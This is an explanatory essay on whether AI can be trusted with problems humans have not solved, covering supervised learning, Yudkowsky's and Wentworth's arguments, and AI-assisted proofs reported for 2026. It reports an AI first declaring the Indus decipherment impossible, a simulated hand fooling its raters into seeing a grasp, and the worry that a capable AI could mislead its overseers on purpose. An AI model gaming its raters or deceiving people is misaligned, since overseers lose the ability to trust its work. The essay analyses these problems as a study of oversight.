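# Must Humans Solve a Problem Before AI Can Be Trusted to Solve It?

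## What supervised learning needs and what makes a problem unsolved

Supervised learning trains a computer model on examples that come with target answers, so that the model's outputs move towards those answers. Since somebody or something must already have the answers, can such a model help with problems nobody has solved? And if it produced a solution, would anyone have grounds to believe it before people had solved the problem themselves?

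The Indus script, a current case, survives as short rows of signs, typically about five, on seals carved some 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), Claude first told Raj that the task was impossible because there is no Rosetta stone, a text that would give the same message in Indus signs and in a known language. Raj remembered that scholars had deciphered Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece, without one, and began imitating their method.

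He and his collaborator assumed that most signs stand for whole words. They used AI to guess what each sign depicts (a fish, for instance), translate the guesses into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, and assess which language gave the proper names that best fit the seals. Tamil came out ahead. As a control, they scrambled the signs and ran the comparison again. Then Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran the same code with Japanese and got a Japanese reading of the same seal. Because the procedure can also find Japanese on an Indus seal, its Tamil result is weak evidence of the seals' language.

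### How supervised learning works

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, explains supervised learning with a collection of images, each marked "cat" or "non-cat". Each image is an input, and its marking is the label. A label is the target answer attached to a training example, whether a person or something else supplied it. The model is a formula that turns an image into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters.

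To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has only one parameter, w, which multiplies one measured feature of the photo, x, such as how pointed the ears are. The label is 1 for a cat and 0 for anything else. For one photo of a cat, x is 0.5 and w is currently 0.6, so the model outputs 0.3 when the label is 1. A loss function measures how far the output is from the label. With squared error, the loss is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

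The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2(wx − 1)x, which here equals −0.7. Because the slope is negative, raising w will lower the loss. The training program then raises w by a tenth of the slope's size, to 0.67. The output for this photo becomes 0.335, and the loss drops to about 0.44. Repeating such steps over many photos is called gradient descent. Large networks have billions of parameters arranged in many layers, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together, but each step has this same form.

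This works only if the loss can reflect small changes in the model. *Supplement to why AI alignment could be hard* describes a simpler score that gives the model one point for each correct label on ImageNet, a collection of photos that people have labeled with terms such as "bicycle" or "Beagle". That score is fine for comparing finished models, but it is little help in deciding which way to adjust a parameter, because a tiny adjustment usually leaves the score unchanged.

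Last, someone runs the model on photos that were not used in training. Performance on such cases is called generalisation, and it is the purpose of training, since people already have the labels for the training photos.

Supervised learning trains and tests a model against labels, not against the ground truth (the answer that is in fact correct). If an annotator marked a fox as a cat, training pushes the model towards calling foxes cats, and a test set with the same mistake will score that answer as correct. Whether a model can still become more accurate than its labels is an empirical question. The annotators supplied answers to particular cases. Nobody gave the model a method for telling cats from foxes, and nobody has written rules for this that work nearly as well as a trained network.

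### Where the targets come from

Hand-marked photos are only one source of targets. A weather model can use the temperature a thermometer recorded the next day, so its label comes from an event and requires no human judgment. Language models get their targets from text. Kirgis (2025), in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment*, gives the example of a detective story that breaks off just before the murderer's name. The model has to predict the missing word, and the label is the word the writer used. In this method, called self-supervised learning, any word in the text can serve as part of the input or as the label. The label always matches the text, but it may be wrong about the world if the writer was mistaken.

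A program can also create targets. To train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, a program adds a known amount of random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict the noise. After training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture is left.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries things and receives a score, but never sees the right answer. In chess, the usual example, the score is a win or a loss at the end of a long game, which doesn't show which moves were responsible. Rothschild describes how temporal difference learning addresses this problem. The system learns to predict how promising a position is, using its own estimate from slightly later in the game as the target. If it rated a position at 0.5 and rates the game at 0.7 a few moves later, training raises the earlier rating. The only value that comes from outside the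 system is the final result, which is determined by the rules of chess.

People can also rate outputs instead of producing them. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* describes a project in which human raters marked whether thousands of machine-written story continuations contained an injury. A classifier trained on those ratings could then rate a thousand new continuations itself and pick the least violent. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues described the general method, which is to learn a reward function from interaction with a user and then optimise it by reinforcement learning. They proposed this because users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want, and so can't write the reward function themselves.

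Rothschild argues that supervised learning is at the core of nearly all these systems, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to generate the targets. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has objected that supervised learning does not happen in nature, pointing out that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild agrees that learning from ready-made labels doesn't happen in nature, but replies that learners may construct supervised sub-problems from their own experience. It is reasonable to think this stretches the word "supervised" when the target is the learner's own later guess. For unsolved problems, what the method is called matters less than the fact, which both men would accept, that targets can exist without human-written answers.

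Rothschild adds a caveat to the thesis: almost any learning problem can trivially be given some evaluative signal, but the achievement in language, images and games was finding signals precise and tractable enough for networks to learn from. Researchers have not found such signals for every problem. His example is that deep networks, even with extensive data, do not recover Newton's laws from observations of physical systems that obey them.

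### What can be unknown about a problem

An unsolved problem is a question to which no person has an established correct answer. That leaves a good deal open about what people do know. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1996), in *Towards a Mathematical Science of Computation*, a paper from 1962 in a later typesetting, defined a problem by the criterion for accepting a proposed solution, and added that one can understand a problem completely "without having any method of solution". His distinction between a problem and a procedure for solving it can be taken further. At least five things may be known or unknown:

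- that the problem exists;
- what would count as a solution;
- how to check a proposed solution;
- the answers to some instances of the problem;
- a method that yields answers.

People can pose a problem that doesn't exist, and deciphering the Indus script may be an example. One study has questioned whether the signs record language at all, suggesting that they are more like coats of arms or makers' marks. If that is right, there are no sentences to read. The opposite case is a real problem that nobody has posed, such as an unnoticed flaw in a widely used program. It is on no list of open questions, and no one is collecting training examples for it.

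Social policy is the standard example of not knowing what would count as a solution. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that such problems, which they called "wicked", have no definitive description, and that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good or objective definition of equity to measure policies against. Two officials could agree on every fact about a housing programme and still disagree about whether it had worked. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, makes a milder version of the point with an architect who starts designing an original house without a definite criterion for testing a design. Simon thought this was neither hopeless nor unusual. He saw no real boundary between well structured and ill structured problems, and thought that much of the effort of solving a problem goes into giving it structure.

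A clear criterion doesn't guarantee a usable check, meaning a procedure that can tell whether a proposed answer is right without having produced it. Simon's example is the best move in chess. It is well defined, since one could in principle follow every line of play to its end, but no machine can do that for an ordinary position, so programs maximise an approximate evaluation instead. Outside games, the obstacle is often time or money. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) points to scientific problems where success is clearly defined but slow or expensive to observe. Whether a drug taken at forty prevents dementia at eighty is such a problem, because the outcome is clear but takes forty years to observe.

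In other cases the check is ready and only the answer is missing. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved, with scripts that evaluate proposed answers automatically. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) similarly requires each research problem to come with a success criterion, which need not be an answer known in advance. However, according to *OEIS Open* (2026), a study of how many mathematical conjectures language models can prove, the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is no object such as a number or a graph for a script to check. The proof itself must then be checked, either by experts or, if it is a formal proof, by a program such as Lean that can verify every step.

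Other problems are solved for some instances but not others. One example is whether the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ⁿ + 1/3ⁿ + 1/4ⁿ + ..., written ζ(n), is irrational, meaning that it can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. Mathematicians have long known that it is irrational for every even n, and Roger Apéry proved the same for n = 3 in 1978. For n = 5, they knew what a proof would have to establish but had no method that could establish it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, listed this case as open until it was resolved in 2026. Whether a problem counts as unsolved can also depend on who keeps the list. *OpenFrontiers* removed one problem after a re-examination of its entries because the answer was already in the literature.

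Supervised learning needs answers to only some instances of a problem, and it produces a method. Machine learning therefore routinely handles problems that are unsolved only in the sense that nobody can state a method, as with the cats. The difficulty starts where no instance has an established answer, or where the problem has only one instance, as with ζ(5) and the Indus script. A model working on either has to use what it learned elsewhere, from other proofs or from scripts that people have already deciphered, and whether that carries over is a question about generalisation.

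### The training claim and the trust claim

People who doubt that AI can help with unsolved problems tend to make two claims at once, though either could be true without the other. The training claim is that nobody can train an AI to solve a problem without already having the solution to train it on. The trust claim is that nobody could rely on an AI's solution until people had solved the problem independently.

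McCarthy's *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* calls a problem well-defined if there is a test that will confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. If such a problem has a solution, a machine can eventually find it by trying candidates, dividing its time among them so that it never gets stuck on a test that doesn't finish. The machine needs no training or labels, and its answer is exactly as trustworthy as the test. This method is too inefficient for research, and McCarthy compared it to looking for a proof by checking all possible English essays in some order. He also noted that not every worthwhile problem is well-defined in this sense. Some have more or less satisfactory answers but no way of deciding, in reasonable time, whether a given answer could be improved.

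In the Indus case, by contrast, nobody had correct readings to train Claude on, but Claude helped produce readings anyway. A better system, trained on every deciphered script, might produce the correct ones. The archaeologists would then have a correct decipherment but no bilingual text to check it against, so they might be unable to tell it from Raj's.

People conflate the two claims, probably because a good check counts against both. In mathematics or programming, the same check can score a model's attempts during training and then verify the finished result. *Beyond Fixed Representations* observes that AI discovery has advanced fastest where verification is formal, automated and takes few resources. Without such a check, the claims need separate arguments. The training claim depends on whether useful targets can come from elsewhere, such as related problems with known answers. The trust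 claim depends on what other reasons people can find to believe or disbelieve a result, and these need not include the answer. Garlapati, for example, can't read the Indus script either. His Japanese reading left open what the seal says, but it gave people a good reason not to accept the Tamil one.

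## The case that humans must solve the problem first

The case against handing an unsolved problem to AI has five steps:

1. Supervised learning moves a model towards answers that someone or something has marked correct.
2. For an unsolved problem, nobody can mark the correct answer.
3. So training cannot aim at the solution.
4. If the model produces an answer anyway, nobody can tell whether it is right.
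5. So people can trust AI with the problem only after they have solved it themselves.

Steps 1 to 3 make up the training claim, and steps 4 and 5 make up the trust claim. Someone who thinks a model might find the correct reading of the Indus script, but that nobody would recognise it as correct, needs only steps 4 and 5. The first three steps are enough for someone who thinks no model will ever find the correct reading, since there would be no correct reading to recognise.

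The argument has two gaps. Step 3 follows only if answers to the problem itself are the only useful targets, and step 5 follows only if solving the problem is the only way to learn to judge an answer. The argument's best defenders mostly avoid these assumptions by making narrower claims.

The conclusion is also odd for a problem with a single instance. If mathematicians prove that ζ(5) is irrational, they have little need to trust an AI to prove it. The conclusion makes more sense for problems with many instances, such as diagnosing a disease, where "solving it first" can mean that doctors diagnose some patients themselves and leave the rest to a model.

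### What labels leave out

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building what they had learned into more powerful AI as its basic values. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Hibbard's AI, if it became far more capable than people, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that such an advanced AI would recognise expressions better than any human, so a smiley face could hardly fool it. Yudkowsky explained in *Magical Categories* (2008) why he thought the proposal would fail.

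Yudkowsky's response begins with how little a set of labelled examples can determine about other cases. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into "smile" and "not smile". If somebody labels ten of the images, 2⁶ = 64 of those divisions agree with every label. For each of the six unlabelled images, 32 of the 64 divisions make it a smile and 32 don't, so the labels alone don't help classify the rest. Yudkowsky does the count for images 256 pixels on a side, which have 65,536 pixels each. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such images, and 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) ways to divide them.

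A learner therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to prefer some divisions over others that fit the examples equally well. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the training set contains three smiles, along with some frowns, cats, a boat and a car. The AI later encounters a molecular smiley face. The training labels are consistent with either counting it as a smile or leaving it out. Which is correct depends only on what Hibbard wants, and the photos don't record that. Yudkowsky describes the labels as a shadow of the process that produced them, here a person's intelligence and preferences, because many different concepts can fit the same labels.

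The same count applies to recognising cats, yet networks trained on labelled cats do well on new photos, so this can't be the whole argument. Apparently their inductive bias is often close enough to what people have in mind. Yudkowsky claims that success carries over when the new cases come from the same source as the training cases, but that nothing in statistics guarantees it once the sources differ even slightly.

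To illustrate this, he tells a story about the US Army that he had come across in several versions but could not trace to a source. Researchers take 100 photos of camouflaged tanks and 100 of empty forest, train a network on half of each, and test it on the other half. It classifies every test photo correctly. The Pentagon then runs its own tests and finds the network no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

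The story of the tank-detecting neural network is probably untrue. The essayist Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found that they differ on almost everything, including the decade, the army, and whether the network had picked up on clouds, shadows or the developing of the film. The story probably began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes an email in which Fredkin recalled a talk, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had stood up and suggested that it had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Gwern found no sign that anyone ever confirmed this, and the project that Fredkin probably heard about seems to have processed its photos in a way that removes absolute brightness. Gwern thinks that skewed training sets are a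 real problem but that the story exaggerates it, because if they regularly ruined deployed systems, people would have plenty of true examples to tell instead.

Even as fiction, the story helps a defender of step 4, the claim that nobody can tell whether an output is right. In the story, the Pentagon found the fault because it knew which of its own photos contained tanks. If nobody could tell a tank from a tree, the network would have passed its test and stayed in service. A test on held-out examples supports a model only for cases like those examples, and when a problem is unsolved, nobody has the answers to new cases that would reveal a difference.

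Yudkowsky's more distinctive point concerns categories whose boundaries depend on what people value. Suppose someone trains an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asks it whether switching off Terri Schiavo's life support would be murder. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over her treatment. Yudkowsky argues that the training pictures could not settle the question, even by induction. No ancient Greek was on life support with a largely destroyed brain, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to use the moral considerations her case raises, and the labels contain no information about them.

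The claim that nobody can mark the correct answer applies especially strongly here, because people had not yet worked out what they thought. Yudkowsky believes that this is still true of most of the borderline cases the future could bring. In mathematics, by contrast, whether ζ(5) is irrational never depended on anybody's wishes. The answer followed from axioms that people already accepted, even though nobody had labelled it. The argument from values therefore gives good reason to doubt an AI that settles new ethical questions by generalising from cases people have already judged, but little reason to think that AI can't solve open problems in mathematics.

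Yudkowsky thought that neither learning from human-labelled examples nor definitions written by people could solve the problem. He left open in this essay what would, and he did not conclude that people should judge all the new cases first.

### Knowing the problem by hand

Labels also require someone to have identified the categories first. A hospital can train a model to diagnose a disease from patients' records only if some of the records name the disease, which means someone must already have noticed that certain patients had the same illness. A model trained in 1975 on every diagnosis then on file could not have diagnosed AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981. This earlier human work is easy to forget when using public medical datasets, because they come with the diagnoses filled in.

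This is a sound point about supervised learning, but it gives the five-step argument little support. The doctors who first described the disease had no labels for it and noticed a pattern in their patients. Children, too, pick up many concepts before they learn the words for them. So people can discover a category they didn't already have, and whether a machine can do the same depends on kinds of learning that don't start from labels.

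Yudkowsky made a more sweeping case for understanding first in an earlier parable about artificial arithmetic. In it, people count and add sheep by instinct, without knowing how, and nobody has invented formal arithmetic. Their calculators use a huge table of sums that experts typed in, which only covers numbers up to one hundred, so entering two hundred plus two hundred returns an error. Philosophers argue that no machine can really add. Other people propose training a neural network instead. They argue that the brain is a neural network, and that nobody needs to know how a network does arithmetic as long as it does it.

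Yudkowsky concluded from the parable that the calculators can only play back knowledge that came from outside them, because they lack the process that generates it. He also concluded that the people keep inventing ways to work around their own ignorance when they should be removing it. His real example comes from AI, where researchers once proposed dozens of competing logics to capture certain kinds of inference. For example, a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, but much less so if there has just been a small earthquake. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explained such cases together using graphical models, which represent how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. His work also showed why the earlier logics had needed so many patches.

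The parable has turned out to be a poor prediction. One of the proposals it ridicules is training a neural network without knowing how it will do the job, which is how developers produced today's language models and image classifiers. They did need insights, but mostly about how to build and train networks, and much less about how people recognise cats or form sentences.

The ignorance in the parable also differs from the ignorance in step 2. People in the parable lack a method of addition, but they know the answers. Any of them could label two hundred plus two hundred as "four hundred", so they could make as many training examples as they liked. The warning is stronger when people lack the answers too, because then nobody can easily check whether a clever workaround has worked.

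Practitioners make a more modest claim. In *Why Must You Know How to Handle Data Manually*, Justin Skycak grants that an algorithm can in theory solve a problem its user can't, but says that in practice the model usually fails at first. To fix it, someone has to spot where its behaviour departs from what it should do, which takes enough understanding of the problem to run sanity checks on the model and the data. He adds that the common approach of training a model on human decisions requires people who can make those decisions.

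In a 2016 experiment that Gwern describes, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the picture, then gave people explanations of how it reached its answers. Almost everyone found the fault, and their trust in the classifier fell sharply. They could find the fault because they already knew that snow in a picture doesn't make the animal a wolf.

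Someone can meet Skycak's requirement while still far from solving the problem. Garlapati cast doubt on the Tamil reading of the Indus seals without being able to read them. Skycak's version therefore supports a weaker form of step 4, namely that people who know nothing about a problem will have trouble telling whether an output is right.

### The client and the expert

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a much fuller argument that human understanding is needed. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people want, including systems far more capable than people. Nobody has solved this problem for such systems, and many researchers hope AI will do much of the work. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth argued that this hope overlooks the people who would be giving the AI its instructions.

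He starts from a comedy sketch called "The Expert". A client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw this. (On a flat sheet, at most two lines can be perpendicular to each other, because any third would be parallel to one of them or meet both at a slant.) The client concludes that it is possible in principle.

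Wentworth thinks that when people hire out intellectual work they couldn't do themselves, their requests are normally partly incoherent. With luck, a competent and well-meaning expert ignores the incoherent parts and supplies what the client needs. Otherwise, the expert may deliver something that looks right and hide its flaws, or may guess badly at what the client wants. Sometimes both believe they have understood each other when neither has. If AI did the alignment research, people would be the client. Proposals for handing over this research focus on improving the expert, for instance by fine-tuning a language model to write alignment research or by having several copies of a model discuss it. Wentworth says that none of them addresses the client's ignorance, which he expects to be the main obstacle.

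His example involves a language model that only continues text. Somebody asks it whether people will be happy with the outcome of an action it has just proposed, and it predicts what text would be likely to follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is only predicting text. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer because the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. They all miss that the answer has no particular connection with whether anyone will be happy.

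Wentworth guessed that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would catch this mistake, and he expected real mistakes to be subtler. Developers now train their models to answer questions, so this exact mistake has become less likely. But people can still take a true finding about a model as the answer to a different question.

Wentworth finds the sketch too optimistic in one respect, because the client has managed to hire a real expert. He explains why that is unlikely using the "design paradox", an idea from *Great Hackers* (2004) by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. Graham observed that a company can't make its products beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste won't recognise one. They can't judge a portfolio, and they can't rely on awards or past jobs, which in his view owe more to fashion and connections than to ability. He blamed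 this problem for the ugliness of American cars.

Choosing which behaviour to prompt or train in an AI is the equivalent of hiring. A language model can write like an expert or like someone confident and clueless, and users who can't tell the difference can't reliably get the expert writing. The same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters can't tell expert thinking about alignment from an imitation of it, training won't reliably strengthen the expert thinking.

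Although reinforcement learning needs only a score, it doesn't avoid the first half of the five-step argument if that score comes from people who can't tell good answers from bad, because training then rewards whatever pleases them. A defender who can establish step 4, that nobody can tell whether an output is right, has therefore also established much of step 3, at least where human judgement is the only source of reward.

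Yudkowsky has argued similarly, though he grants that people who can verify a solution can make some progress in training a model to find one. He imagines a foundation that expects human-level AI only around 2050 and wants an AI that would honestly say if this forecast was groundless. The only training data allowed are the foundation's own writings. Whenever the foundation runs an essay contest on what it is getting wrong, its judges reward someone who says the risks are even smaller than they thought. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could use that pattern of approval to produce an AI whose views on the subject are better than the foundation's.

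Graham's essay suggests where the design paradox stops. He says even good programmers can't recognise one another on sight, but they can judge people they have worked with. In the hundred metres, by contrast, everyone knows within ten seconds who is fastest, and mathematicians broadly agree about what makes a good solution. Graham also believes good products tend to win in the market. If so, a car company run by people without taste would at least learn something from its sales. The paradox is most serious in fields that have no clear measure of success and where results arrive late. Wentworth thinks alignment is such a field, because nobody has an AI significantly smarter than people to test ideas on, and by the time somebody does, it will probably be too late.

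### When failure goes unnoticed

Wentworth thinks the clients he describes can't rely on trial and error, as people who can't judge a plan often can, because they don't know that anything has gone wrong. The boss who trusts the text predictor, for example, sees no failure to fix. Wentworth allows that some ignorant clients do notice when a project fails, but he expects that people who don't understand a subject will also tend to miss their failures in it.

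Wentworth had described how this can happen in an earlier essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). A software manager watches a dashboard of error messages and pushes for fewer of them. The developers respond by making the software fail silently. Customers are no better off, and their experience probably gets worse over time as more problems go undetected. Wentworth compares this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person judges whether what an AI did seems good, and training then favours whatever seems good to that person.

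Something like this happened in an early experiment where researchers used human ratings to train a simulated hand to hold a ball. The hand learned to create the illusion of holding the ball, which was easier than holding it and looked the same to the raters. In a reply to Joshua Clymer's *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), a commenter called Vaniver described this experiment and asked readers to imagine the same thing happening with arguments for why an alignment plan will work. A second camera would have exposed the hand's illusion, but it is much less clear what would expose a misleading argument about AI systems that don't exist yet.

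Repeating a test doesn't always help either. In a later debate about automating alignment research, one participant described looking up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals after their release. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The participant thought that researchers had got the lower figure by measuring how fast the chemical disappears from the gap between two nerve cells, wrongly assuming that reabsorption removed it, when most of it drifts away. If so, anyone who repeated either experiment would get the same number again, and somebody would have to ask what the experiment measures to find the error.

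Wentworth also considers whether better software could make up for a client's ignorance. He recalls an aircraft, possibly the B-52, whose pilots kept accidentally retracting the landing gear when landing, because the gear lever sat beside an identical one for the flaps. A little rubber wheel on the gear lever solved the problem, but whoever thought of it had to know which mistake the pilots were making. The designer of an interface for alignment research would likewise need to know what mistakes users were likely to make, and so would have to be an expert or work closely with one.

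Still, trial and error works better in some fields than in others, depending on how quickly and reliably people discover mistakes. Researchers can sometimes make a stubborn problem easier to experiment on by building small versions in which failures are visible. A sensible reading of Wentworth is that feedback deserves less confidence the more it depends on the judgement of people who don't understand the subject.

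### Would people do better alone?

The main objection in the comments on Wentworth's post was that his argument, if correct, counts against human research too. If people are too incompetent to recognise a good idea about alignment, they won't solve alignment by themselves either, because human researchers also have to judge their own and each other's proposals. In that case, the argument gives no reason to prefer human research to AI research.

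This objection seems to me decisive against the plain form of the five-step argument in one respect, which is that solving a problem includes knowing that you have solved it.

If nobody can tell whether an answer is right, people can't meet the demand to solve the problem first. A defender of this demand has to say that people learn to judge answers by working on the problem. But then the real requirement is the ability to judge answers, and solving the problem is only one possible way to get it.

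One participant in the discussion said that the two plans tend to attract different people, and that those who want to hand alignment to AI are usually trying to avoid its hard parts, so they understand the problem less well than those who work on it directly. Another participant said this didn't describe him. He thought people should do alignment research now partly so that they could automate it better later. He also thought that if today's researchers would succeed with a lot more time, they would be reasonably likely to succeed with many AI systems of roughly human ability.

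A better reply was that people's expertise can grow. If people can't judge an AI's alignment research today, they can't solve alignment today either. As they come to understand alignment better, they can judge more of the AI's research and so hand over more of the work.

In response, someone suggested that people might outsource the checking too, by having an AI propose ways of verifying alignment research and then verifying only those proposals. The reply compared this to the client from the sketch saying that she needn't learn anything about lines or colours, because she will hire somebody to devise a verification plan and check the plan herself, when she would do better to take a piece of paper and draw some lines. The person who had made the suggestion answered that the client can at least look at a drawing to see if it is what she wanted, whereas a bad solution to alignment can be intuitively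 compelling. That is a fair difference between the cases, but it makes outsourcing the checking look worse.

Others objected that Wentworth's argument proves too much, since people successfully hire others for intellectual work all the time, often because it is easier to become confident in work than to produce it. A later reviewer of the post raised a similar objection. The reviewer also considered training an AI to explain its answers in whatever way best helps its audience, which might prevent some of the misunderstandings between client and expert. But it is hard to know whether good explanations on familiar subjects would carry over to alignment, where the audience can't reliably test them. The reviewer thought that a cautious laboratory, moving one step at a time, might still get some use out of AIs as researchers, and that a reckless one would probably carry out whatever reckless plan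 its AI suggested.

Wentworth recommends that people who hope to outsource alignment learn more about it. Ideally they would be experts themselves, but he expects partial knowledge to help in proportion. In his example, a boss who had thought about ways for AI to go wrong other than deception would be more likely to notice the mistake, though still not likely enough to be reassuring. He advises people to study the difficult parts of the problem, because familiarity with techniques that work on present systems won't help if those techniques stop working on much more intelligent ones. He doubts that anyone will understand the difficult parts very well in time.

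This is considerably weaker than the demand for a prior solution in step 5. A client who knows some geometry can reject the seven perpendicular lines without being good at drawing. Someone who accepts all of Wentworth's argument could still give an AI the parts of a problem that people understand well enough to judge, while continuing to study the rest.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different reason for distrust in a passage from their 2025 book that Clymer quotes. They argue that an AI able to solve the hardest form of the alignment problem would be too intelligent and too dangerous to trust. A better-informed client would help less here, because the AI might mislead people on purpose. Clymer's answer is to start with systems whose work people can still check and have those systems build their successors. The worry matters most where people have to take an AI's word for something, and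 much less for a formal proof that ζ(5) is irrational, because a program can verify each step even if the AI that wrote it can't be trusted.

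## The case that AI can find problems and solutions people have missed

A question can have an answer that nobody has found. The infinite sum ζ(3), for example, was irrational long before Apéry proved it. Whether people have found an answer depends on who has looked, for how long and with what methods, so the lack of a known answer is only a rough guide to how hard it is to reach. A system that searches more widely or reasons better than people might therefore find answers they have missed. It might also notice questions that nobody has thought to ask.

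Apéry had learned mathematics from theorems that other people had already proved, and he had no answer key for his own proof either. If a lack of marked answers kept a learner from solving new problems, no student would ever have gone beyond the textbook. A defender of the five-step argument can say that people learn in some way that machines don't. That may be so, but then the argument depends far more on that difference than on the missing labels.

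Taken literally, the demand that people solve a problem first also rules out using AI to add to knowledge. A mathematician could not ask a model to prove a new theorem, and a drug company could not ask one to find a new cure.

This shows that a machine might solve an unsolved problem, but until recently there was only modest evidence that one would. In 2025 the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any of these results in a few months. At that point it was reasonable to say that AI was saving experts time on problems they hadn't got round to.

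### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about how regularly the prime numbers are spread that became the most famous open problem in mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n differs from the number expected under this model by at most about √n, ignoring some slowly growing factors. For n = 1,000,000, the expected number is about 78,627 and the actual number is 78,498, a difference of about 130, which is well below √n = 1,000. However many such cases a computer confirms, they don't prove the claim for every n.

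Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis as the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. Riemann looked for a proof but set the search aside after "some fleeting vain attempts".

By 1896 mathematicians had proved that the number of primes up to n, divided by n/ln(n), approaches 1 as n grows, but this still allows errors far larger than √n. Later work showed that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In October 2026 an AI proof established that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line. Earlier work had shown only that the distance is less than 1/2. Aaronson says the new result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann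 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent ones by AI.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude and which ran to about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct.

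Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Stepanov had already proved a similar statement about a different kind of number system. His proof relies on a device called multiplicity, which is hard to reproduce for whole numbers because that would mean something like differentiating them. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he steered the project to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example is a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, and Alpöge expects that line to astonish other mathematicians.

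Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of AI, objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Claude couldn't have done this alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided it for months. Marcus may well be right, but Alpöge had no proof to guide Claude towards. He narrowed the search by judging what looked promising, as a good supervisor does for a doctoral student. That is much less than the prior solution the five-step argument requires.

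### VP ≠ VNP

People contributed less to the next solution. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked how hard it is to compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers. If a two-by-two grid has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a larger grid, both formulas contain one product for every way of choosing a single entry from each row and column. The only difference is that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign.

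A 20-by-20 grid has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, such products. The minus signs let a computer find the determinant of an n-by-n grid in roughly n³ steps, without listing every product. Nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists for computations built from additions and multiplications. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that such computations can evaluate in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. VNP includes the permanent, so a proof that the permanent needs more steps than this is also a proof that VP and VNP differ.

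People had made little progress on proving it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), reports that the best results for general computations dated from 1973 and 1983, and that nobody had proved that computing the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes more than about n² log n steps. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that it takes at least 2^(a(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some positive constant a. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, because nᶜ equals 2^(c log n), and a(log n)^(4/3) eventually overtakes c log n however large c is. OpenAI released its own proof later that day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

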